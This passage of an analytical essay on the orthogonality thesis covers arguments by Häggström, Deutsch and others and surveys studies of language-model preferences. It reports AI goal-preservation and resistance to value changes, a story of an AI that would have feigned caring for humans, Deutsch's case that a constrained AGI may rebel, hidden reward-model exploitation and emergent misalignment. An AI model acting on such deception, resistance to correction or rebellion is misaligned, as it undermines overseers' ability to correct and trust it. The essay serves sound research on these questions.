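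His reason is that the machine needs some standard for comparing goals, and until it changes its goal, that standard is its current goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser could switch to protecting ecosystems. It predicts that it will make a million paperclips if it keeps its goal but only a thousand if it switches, since its future self would be busy restoring wetlands. So it keeps its goal. In the same way, a mother would refuse a pill that made her perfectly happy but indifferent to her children, even if she knew she wouldn't regret taking it.

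Keeping its final goal therefore helps a machine achieve almost any final goal, just as staying alive and getting resources do. Häggström calls this goal integrity. We should expect this instrumental goal in very different machines, even if nobody builds it into them.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a brilliant machine couldn't look beyond making paperclips and see that ecosystems were worth more. Häggström answered that if it did, making paperclips had never been its real goal. Its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later admitted that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. This is a serious problem because he could explain away any change of goal, however dramatic, as a sign that we had described the old goal wrongly.

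The same difficulty affects the evidence from people. A lawyer who retrains as a nurse may have acquired a new final goal, or she may always have wanted to be useful and found that the law wasn't the way to do it. Häggström thinks people change direction so often because they don't know clearly what their final goals are, if they have any, and so try things until something suits them. A machine with a clear final goal would change direction less often. The closest human comparison he offers to such a machine is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for his next dose.

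The argument for goal integrity is strongest for an agent that consults one precise goal in every decision, and weaker for an agent with many vague goals that conflict. Someone who wants to be honest and kind but isn't sure which matters more has no settled standard for rejecting a new way of balancing them. Müller and Cannon note that people often reflect on their goals for this reason.

AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, looks like a counterexample to Müller and Cannon. It can deal with any computable environment, so its intelligence isn't narrow, yet it never stops pursuing reward. Their answer is that AIXI has no room for revising its reward. It doesn't consider other goals and decide against them, because its formula contains no step at which it could compare its goal with another. So it can't show that a goal would survive reflection. (Decision theory in general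 has little to say about revising a utility function, although nothing in the mathematics forbids it.)

But AIXI shows that, in theory, an agent could be extremely capable without reflecting on its goal, and that may be enough to make it dangerous. If Müller and Cannon reply that AIXI isn't generally intelligent, they make reflection on goals part of what "general" means. The orthogonality thesis then fails for general intelligence by definition, but people who fear AIXI-like machines have the same reason to fear them as before. Since AIXI can't exist, we still don't know whether a real machine could be that capable without being able to question its aims. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly, and they say they may have missed a sound version of the argument.

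### When changing goals pays

Sometimes the old goal itself gives a machine a reason to change. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, which wants to protect ecosystems, captures the paperclip maximiser and reads its code. It says that it will destroy the prisoner and every paperclip it finds unless the prisoner adopts its goal. If the prisoner obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as a mountain. The paperclip maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, and rewrites its goal. (It might refuse if it followed a decision theory designed to resist blackmail.)

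*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) examines such cases in general. A rational machine should change its utility function only if it expects the change to bring better results by the standard of the old one. This is possible because other agents may treat the machine differently because of its goals, not only its behavior. Otherwise, the machine could apparently get the same results by behaving as if it had changed. So a rational change usually requires that the machine's goals depend on how others treat it and that those others can see at least part of its utility function.

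In one of their examples, a paperclip maximiser asks Alice to lend it her workshop, where it could make 1,000 paperclips, and promises to pay her afterwards. Paying her would use up money for wire, leaving it with 900. Once it has used the workshop, it would get more paperclips by keeping the money. Alice expects this and refuses, so it makes none. But if it visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 200 paperclips, cheating her would be worth only 800, less than the 900 it gets by paying. Alice can then trust it, and it ends up with 900 paperclips.

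Not all such changes would make a machine nicer. If two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two agents with that preference would both get nothing. A machine might also want to keep the ability to lie. In another of their examples, it defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An enemy who knows the castle is strong will leave it alone, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who can't tell will only raid the fields. The machine loses 10 if the castle is destroyed and 2 if the fields are raided. If it can't lie, it will announce the castle's strength whenever it can, so its silence will give away a weak castle, and it will lose 5 on average. If everyone knows it can lie, nobody will believe what it says, and it will lose only 2.

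A machine can also have a good reason for each change to its goal and still end up opposing what it first valued. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser. To build trust, each rewrites its goal to value both objects equally. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt the same goal. By their current standard, the extra thumbtacks from cooperating would make up for having no paperclips, so both agree. The original paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips. It could have prevented this by adding a rule against any change that was bad by the standard of its original goal, but then its ally would have had less reason to trust it.

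If many machines compete so fiercely that a slight disadvantage is fatal, Miller and colleagues think the machines might all give up most of their original goals and end up with nearly the same goal, one suited to survival. They stress that this is only a possibility.

These cases contradict what they call the strong orthogonality thesis, which holds that in any given environment, more or less any intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. A more intelligent machine would understand bargaining better and would therefore change its goal in different ways, so its goal would depend partly on its intelligence. The weak version of the thesis requires only that some environment allows each combination of intelligence and goal. Yudkowsky uses the name "strong orthogonality thesis" for a different claim.

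But these machines change their goals under pressure from others, not because they discover that the goals were bad. The most powerful agent in the world would face no such pressure, so people might have some influence while they can still switch a machine off. In a story that opens the paper, an AI gives weight to human welfare at that stage. It would have preferred to pretend if it could have got away with it, but the change was real, so it still cares about people after it becomes superhuman. Miller and colleagues say that nothing in their analysis weakens the arguments about the risks of AGI.

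### Deutsch on choosing aims

All these machines have a final goal that is separate from the rest of their thinking and serves as the standard for evaluating it. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that no general intelligence would work this way. He bases this on his claim that people are universal explainers, able to create an explanation of anything that can be explained.

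David Deutsch argues that people create explanations by making guesses and criticising them, and that their guesses aren't limited to a list fixed in advance. "Objectives are ideas like any others", so a mind creates and improves its aims in the same way. An AGI could therefore criticise any aim its makers gave it. If some aim were beyond criticism, some ideas would be closed to the program, and it wouldn't be general.

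Deutsch contrasts an AGI with a chess program. A chess game has far too many possible continuations to search, and he says that every improvement since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the program's attention more narrowly to lines likely to win. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also choose to lose, play the most interesting move or invent a new game. A chess program plays well because it can't have such ideas. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a recorded talk, Deutsch and Siskin say that, as a computer program, AI is "the opposite of AGI". *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, an article in The Decoder, covers his response to a test for AGI proposed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In it he says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

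This claim is bolder than that of Müller and Cannon, who think a mind like ours but better would be able to reflect on its goals. Deutsch thinks nobody can make an AGI by setting an objective and training a program to meet it, because an AGI has no fixed task to test it against. He adds that nobody could prove from the program's starting state, without running it, what it will never think.

Deutsch expects some AGIs to be criminals, as some people are, and says AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". But he thinks people raised in an open society have no inherent tendency to violence, and neither would AGIs with full rights and a place in the culture. He also thinks an AGI whose makers forced it to keep one aim would be a slave with a moral right to rebel.

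He also argues that a mind forced to keep one aim would be less capable, citing prehistory as evidence. In his account, early people could already think creatively, but their cultures trained them to dread anything new, so almost nothing improved for hundreds of thousands of years. He would expect a failed AGI to stagnate in the same way rather than turn the planet into paperclips, because it couldn't solve unexpected problems.

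Deutsch's history, which is largely conjecture, doesn't quite fit the machine that people worry about. He says early people dreaded new methods as well as new aims, but a paperclip maximiser would readily adopt any new method that made more paperclips. The comparison with chess programs has a similar weakness. A chess program is limited because it can't consider anything outside the game, but a mind with one fixed goal could still consider things outside that goal. The mathematician Andrew Wiles, for example, spent about seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem and drew on ideas from far outside the original problem. If Deutsch is right about prehistory, minds with the potential to explain anything can also keep the same aims for thousands of generations.

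Deutsch also infers that an agent able to criticise an aim is likely to reject it. A paperclip maximiser could consider every known objection to making paperclips and find none that mattered to it. His inference holds only if criticism can persuade an agent without appealing to the aims it already has.

In the comments on the blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, Häggström (2022) responded to Deutsch's ideas. A commenter had objected that an AI with built-in values would have its makers' goals instead of its own. Häggström answered that the words "your own" add nothing, because any goal an agent has is its own. Our goals came from our genes, upbringing and surroundings, and we don't usually feel enslaved by them. He argued that if giving an AI good values were slavery, raising children to share our values would be slavery too.

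Deutsch can answer the comparison with children by saying that ordinary parents pass on their values without removing the child's ability to reject them, whereas he objects to building an AGI that "cannot help playing chess". But the AGI Häggström has in mind could think anything a person could. It might be like a devoted father who can imagine leaving his family but never would, and nobody would say that such a father lacked the capacity to choose.

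Häggström also attacks Deutsch's claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* that humans and AIs will always be equal in every important sense because people are universal. Häggström says that, by this reasoning, he could never lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, since both are universal explainers. This isn't quite fair, because the passage is about what minds can understand, and Deutsch allows for extra speed and memory. But Häggström is right that equal potential is little protection against an opponent who is far ahead today. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch replies to worries about faster hardware by saying that the same technology will speed up human thought, but that would help only if people got the benefit in time.

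According to the same passage, super-fast AIs will never search the internet creatively for meaning, because they won't want to do such work any more than people do. Universality alone can't support this prediction, because a being that could understand anything might still love searching documents.

### How each concept supports both conclusions

Armstrong also starts from a kind of universality, but uses it to defend the orthogonality thesis. He considers all possible algorithms and asks whether an extremely intelligent one exists for each goal, whereas Deutsch asks what a single mind might come to think. A universal computer could run a program that protects its goal or one that keeps revising it, so the ability to run any program doesn't support either conclusion.

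The idea that intelligence comes in degrees can also support either answer. If we imagine more of human intelligence, we may expect more reflection on goals, but if we think of intelligence as skill at achieving goals, we may expect a more intelligent machine to be better at protecting its goal.

| | Goals can stay fixed | Goals are open to revision |
|---|---|---|
| Degree view | Häggström: greater skill at reaching a goal helps an agent protect it | Müller and Cannon: a mind like ours but better could reflect on its goals |
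| Universality view | Armstrong: the space of all algorithms contains an intelligent one for each goal | Deutsch: a mind that can explain anything can criticise its own aims |

Whether a machine will keep its goals depends on how it evaluates them and on whether it could discover anything about right and wrong that would change its mind. Knowing only that it is "generally intelligent", in either sense, isn't enough to predict this.

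### Whether the new goals would be better

Müller and Cannon consider two extra assumptions that might save the argument for existential risk. One is relativism, the view that no goal is really better than any other. Reflection could then never reveal a better goal, so the orthogonality thesis would hold for general intelligence too. But they think relativists would have to admit that human extinction is bad only by their own ethics, and that relativists couldn't discuss it with someone who disagreed. Häggström calls this a straw man, because he is very sceptical of objective moral truth and still argues about ethics almost daily. People also don't need an objective morality to want to stay alive.

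The other assumption is that a machine could know what is right and have no motivation to do it. Kant thought that moral insight motivates action, and Hume denied this. Müller and Cannon ask whether moral insight without moral motivation is possible, and whether a superintelligence with no motivation at all would be a threat. But a machine without moral motivation could still have other motivations. AlphaGo+++, for example, could recognize that killing people is wrong and do it anyway because its only goal is to win at Go.

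Someone can believe in objective moral truth and still accept the orthogonality thesis. Häggström lists three things that would all have to be true for intelligence to lead a machine to act morally, and he calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order.

| Claim | What could happen if it were false |
|---|---|
| Moral realism: an objectively true morality exists | The machine would have no such truth to find |
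| Moral cognitivism: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is | The machine might never find it |
| Moral internalism: any such agent that knows it will act on it | The machine might know it and ignore it |

(Philosophers more often use "cognitivism" for the view that moral statements can be true or false.) All three claims are controversial. Someone who gave moral realism a 1/2 chance, cognitivism a 1/2 chance if realism is true, and internalism a 1/2 chance if both are true would give all three together a 1/8 chance. Häggström accepts that the possibility of all three being true makes catastrophe less likely. He also admits that if they are true, most of his argument about goal integrity fails, because the machine would then have a standard other than its current goal. But unless we are certain of all three claims, some of the risk remains.

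Even a machine that always did the right thing might not be good for us. Suppose morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a perfectly moral superintelligence might replace us with what Bostrom calls hedonium, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Bostrom has suggested that if we ever have to choose between our own good and the universe's, we could keep the Milky Way and let the machine fill the other hundred billion or so galaxies with pleasure. Müller and Cannon also think some arguments favour human extinction as the ethically best outcome, although they don't endorse that position.

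The result of reflection might also depend on where a machine starts. Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures a machine's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. The path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but it always ends at the morally correct goal if the Tall Order is right. An intermediate possibility is that there are a limited number of endpoints, as rain falling on a mountain range ends up in one of several lakes. Designers then couldn't give a machine just any lasting goal, but they could try to find out which endpoints are good for people and choose a starting goal that leads to one of them.

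## What trained AI systems show about goals

If goals change through reflection and converge on only a few endpoints, AI models might already be moving towards those endpoints as they improve. If goals are unrelated to intelligence, a model's capability should not predict its preferences. Researchers can look for both patterns in language models and can also retrain a model to see whether its goals change.

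A language model has no separate utility function that researchers could read, so they must infer its aims from its answers and actions. They usually use "preference" to mean only a tendency to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything. An experiment might show that a particular combination of ability and goal is possible, that ordinary training tends to produce it, or that a model has something steady enough to call a goal, but good evidence for one of these claims may do little to support the others.

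### Preferences from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question repeatedly, in both orders, and calculated a utility for each outcome that varies randomly around an average. For example, if a horse has an average utility of 1 and a kayak 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the horse about 84% of the time.

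A utility function describes a model well only if the model's choices are consistent. Someone choosing by coin toss would have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues found a rate below 1%. Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge made fewer circular choices and rated gambles closer to the average value of the possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time.

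More capable models also had more similar preferences. They tended to be more opposed to gaining power by force and to having their own values changed. Their opposition to value changes resembles Häggström's goal integrity, although Mazeika and colleagues note that it doesn't show models actively resisting such changes.

Ability and preferences did not vary independently in these models. This is evidence against the claim that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated, but not against Bostrom's claim about which combinations are possible. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models have similar preferences because they learned from much the same text. If so, the similarity reflects their training data more than their intelligence.

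Some of the preferences were disturbing. To find how many lives in one country GPT-4o treated as equal to one life in another, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country:

**Utility of *N* lives = *a* × ln *N* + *b***

If *a* is 1 for two countries but *b* is 2.3 higher for the second, one life in the second country is worth about ten in the first, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States.

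### What a forced choice measures

These ratios depend on how researchers ask the question. Rewording the question makes GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities much weaker, and letting a model reason before it answers brings the ratios much closer to one. It is therefore risky to conclude that GPT-4o would actually sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person.

The order of the options also affects a model's choices. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the model has to choose. They support this by showing that averaging over the two orders produces utilities that better predict a model's choices.

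*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raised a similar problem with questionnaires about which culture's values a model shares. People who use them assume that the answers reflect the model rather than the design of the test, and that a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues will agree with it on others. The paper tested these assumptions and found serious limitations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts tests of consistent choice as a way to check a particular system, but not as evidence of a stable utility function, because the results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

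A model could also answer a fixed set of questions consistently without having values that carry over to new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) by making some of Mazeika's outcomes better or worse by degrees. For example, a statement about a new medicine might go in seven steps from slight relief to a complete cure. A model that prefers slight relief to a new library should also prefer the cure to the library.

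The test used 100 ladders, each a series of statements that improved step by step, and compared every step with 30 other statements. Each model therefore had 3,000 chances to be consistent, one for each ladder and comparison statement. It passed each one if it never became less likely to choose the ladder's statement as that statement improved.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
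|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Consistency didn't rise steadily with size, since Mini did better than the full model. Reasoning made all three models more consistent. The test is strict, because one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure. Other AI models also wrote the ladders and did much of the checking. But Ajayi and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that a neat ranking of 500 outcomes amounts to a coherent set of values. If a model answers differently after reasoning, it is also unclear which answers should count as its preferences.

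### Preferences that models act on

Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked models what they preferred, and didn't give them the things they chose, such as a kayak. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start doing whatever they chose. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In one experiment, models chose between shorter and longer versions of a task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, or writing a shorter or longer list of crossword clues. When tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of output, models tended to choose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models. When models could choose which question to answer, nearly all of them preferred invitations to reflect on abstract topics, which resembled what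 they wrote when free to write anything, over real questions from Quora. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

More capable models again made fewer circular choices. For the Quora-style questions, the correlation between ability and the rate of circular choices was −0.67, or −0.60 without the models that strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position. For a set of professional tasks, the correlation without those models was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues' results therefore support Mazeika's finding on consistency, but less firmly for professional work.

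The models seemed more alike in some tasks than in others. Pairs of models had a median correlation of 0.79 in how they ranked question types, but correlations of only about 0.5 to 0.6 in how they ranked professional fields. When Wang and colleagues gave them free time and tools such as web search, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

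Wang and colleagues argue that nobody deliberately trained models to dislike tedious work, since many customers want AI to do it. But people often write that such work is boring, so models could have picked up the dislike from text, much as Heylighen says they absorb human values. Wang and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to versions of the models from before companies trained them to be assistants.

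A model might choose something when offered it but not work harder to get it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured the preferences of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The utilities they calculated predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the calculation. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for a competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of other AI models judged the entries without seeing the prompts.

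| Prompt for the first entry | Prompt for the second entry | Share of wins for the first entry |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked highly | Outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urged the model to do its best | Didn't urge it | 76.8% |
| Called the model "world-class" | Called it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The models could clearly write better or worse, but promising an outcome they had ranked highly made no detectable difference to their entries. Perhaps they didn't believe in the sponsor. Consequences did have some effect, since the models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, but Zhou and Ackerman had chosen harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to reject.

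The two studies' results are compatible because a preference can guide a choice without motivating extra effort. Someone may always choose tea over coffee but work no harder when the prize is tea. An agent with a final goal in Bostrom's sense should be willing to act to promote it, and Zhou and Ackerman's experiment gives no sign that these models had such goals.

### Giving a model an unusual aim

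Researchers can test the orthogonality thesis more directly by trying to train a strange goal into a capable system. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues taught a language model about errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors while keeping this objective hidden. The model also exploited errors that it had learned about but had not been trained to exploit, which looks more like pursuing an aim than repeating a trained habit.

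This experiment suggests that a language model can have at least one odd aim alongside its general abilities. It doesn't show how often such aims arise by accident, because Marks and colleagues deliberately trained this one. The aim was also fairly close to what ordinary training encourages, since training already rewards answers that score well. It might be much harder to train a model to care about something unrelated, such as the number of red cars in Lisbon.

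Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace a model's preferences more broadly. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having a language model play people with profiles drawn from US census data, and recorded the simulated citizens' choices between pairs of outcomes. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 of those choices. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on questions it hadn't seen rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open questions, it named the option it rated highest 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before training, so it still used its preferences about as much as before.

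The retraining changed which answers the model preferred, but the test questions used the same 373 outcomes as the training questions, paired differently. A model that had learned how the assembly felt about each outcome could do well on the test without adopting the assembly's values in any deeper sense. However, Mazeika and colleagues report that the model's political bias also fell.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise treats further training as a way to give a model a chosen economic preference, though the models' choices were already almost perfectly consistent before such training. Wang and colleagues note that all the models in that study avoided risk, but to quite different degrees, so capable models don't all have the same preferences even without deliberate retraining. These results make it more plausible that models with similar ability can have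 different aims, at least across the modest range of aims that researchers have tried.

### Changing more than one aim at a time

Training a model to do one thing may change how it behaves elsewhere. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. Afterwards, the models sometimes gave malicious advice or expressed hostility to humans when asked questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for the flawed code for a computer security class.

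The models seem to have learned from the apparent purpose of the code as well as from the code itself. Training may have pushed them towards a general pattern of malicious behaviour that they had already learned from human writing, much as an actor given a villain's lines for one scene may guess how the villain would behave in the others.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why emergent misalignment is stronger on some questions than on others. They looked at activations, the numbers a network calculates as it processes text. The original model's activations on a question could help predict how badly the model would answer it after the narrow training. The training also shifted activations in similar ways for the training examples and the unrelated questions. None of the several learning schedules that Zhang and colleagues tried taught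 the narrow task as well while leaving the model clearly better behaved on other questions.

Emergent misalignment is evidence that ordinary training doesn't change a model's aims one at a time. Someone can replace the scores in a simple chess program and leave the rest of it unchanged, but a developer can't assume that training a model to change one preference will leave its others alone. The computer security examples suggest, however, that a model can learn to write flawed code without becoming hostile. Emergent misalignment is therefore evidence about which combinations training tends to produce, and it doesn't show that any combination is impossible.

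It is also unclear whether the badly behaved models had a new goal. They gave hostile answers only some of the time, and insulting a neighbour, giving bad medical advice and praising a dictator don't necessarily serve any goal. To show that a model had acquired a harmful goal, researchers would need to see it choose different means in different situations to reach the same end.

### Wrong goals and inconsistent mistakes

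A paperclip maximiser would be dangerous partly because it would keep working towards the same goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that this requires more than intelligence, since people are intelligent but often inconsistent and self-defeating. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models make the same mistakes each time or different ones in *The Hot Mess of AI*.

They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

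**Error = bias² + variance**

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is all bias, but if its answers vary between attempts, some of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder tasks take longer, but the pattern remained when they compared shorter and longer attempts at the same task. Even that comparison isn't conclusive, because on some questions long arguments may lead to many different answers and short ones to only a few, whichever model is answering.

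Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions but higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

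Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose an early model has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.01, so its error-incoherence is 10%. A later model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.005. The later model is more accurate and more consistent, but its error-incoherence is 33%. A superintelligence that almost never made a mistake could have a very high score if its few errors came mostly from variance.

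The post also points out that larger Gemma 3 models had lower error-incoherence on four of five groups of questions. In a reply, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout.

Inconsistent results also do not show that a system lacks a goal. A drunk man trying to get home may take a different wrong turning every night. If he gets better at finding his way, he will get home more often, but his goal will be the same. Hägele and colleagues measured whether models reached the right answer, but not whether they were trying to reach something else.

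Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with clear correct answers, and they thought that training had rewarded roughly the right things. If developers rewarded the wrong thing, a more capable model might pursue it more consistently. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, and worry that most of the error would then be bias from a badly chosen training objective. Their findings give some reason to doubt that today's models resemble paperclip maximisers when they fail, but they are weak evidence about models trained towards a bad goal.

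### Goals that nobody has tested

Successfully training a goal into a capable system shows that one combination of goal and ability is possible. A failed attempt shows less, because another method might have worked. Researchers could never test all goals, because there are infinitely many, so a general conclusion would need an argument like Armstrong's as well as experiments.

The goals that researchers have tested are also an unusual sample, because researchers can train and test only goals that they can describe and measure progress towards. Language models learn mostly from human writing, and companies then train most of them to be helpful assistants. If these models share a preference, that may reflect their training rather than a limit on intelligent systems in general. A system that had learned without human text might have preferences that questionnaires about things like kayaks and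 carbon taxes would not reveal.

None of the models in these experiments was a superintelligence, so the results don't show whether an unusual goal would survive a large increase in ability. Researchers could learn more by training copies of one model towards different goals, then comparing them at several levels of ability. If certain goals repeatedly made models less capable, or disappeared as the models improved, that would be evidence of a link between intelligence and goals. If the goals lasted, there would be better evidence for the orthogonality thesis than there is now, though only for the goals tested.
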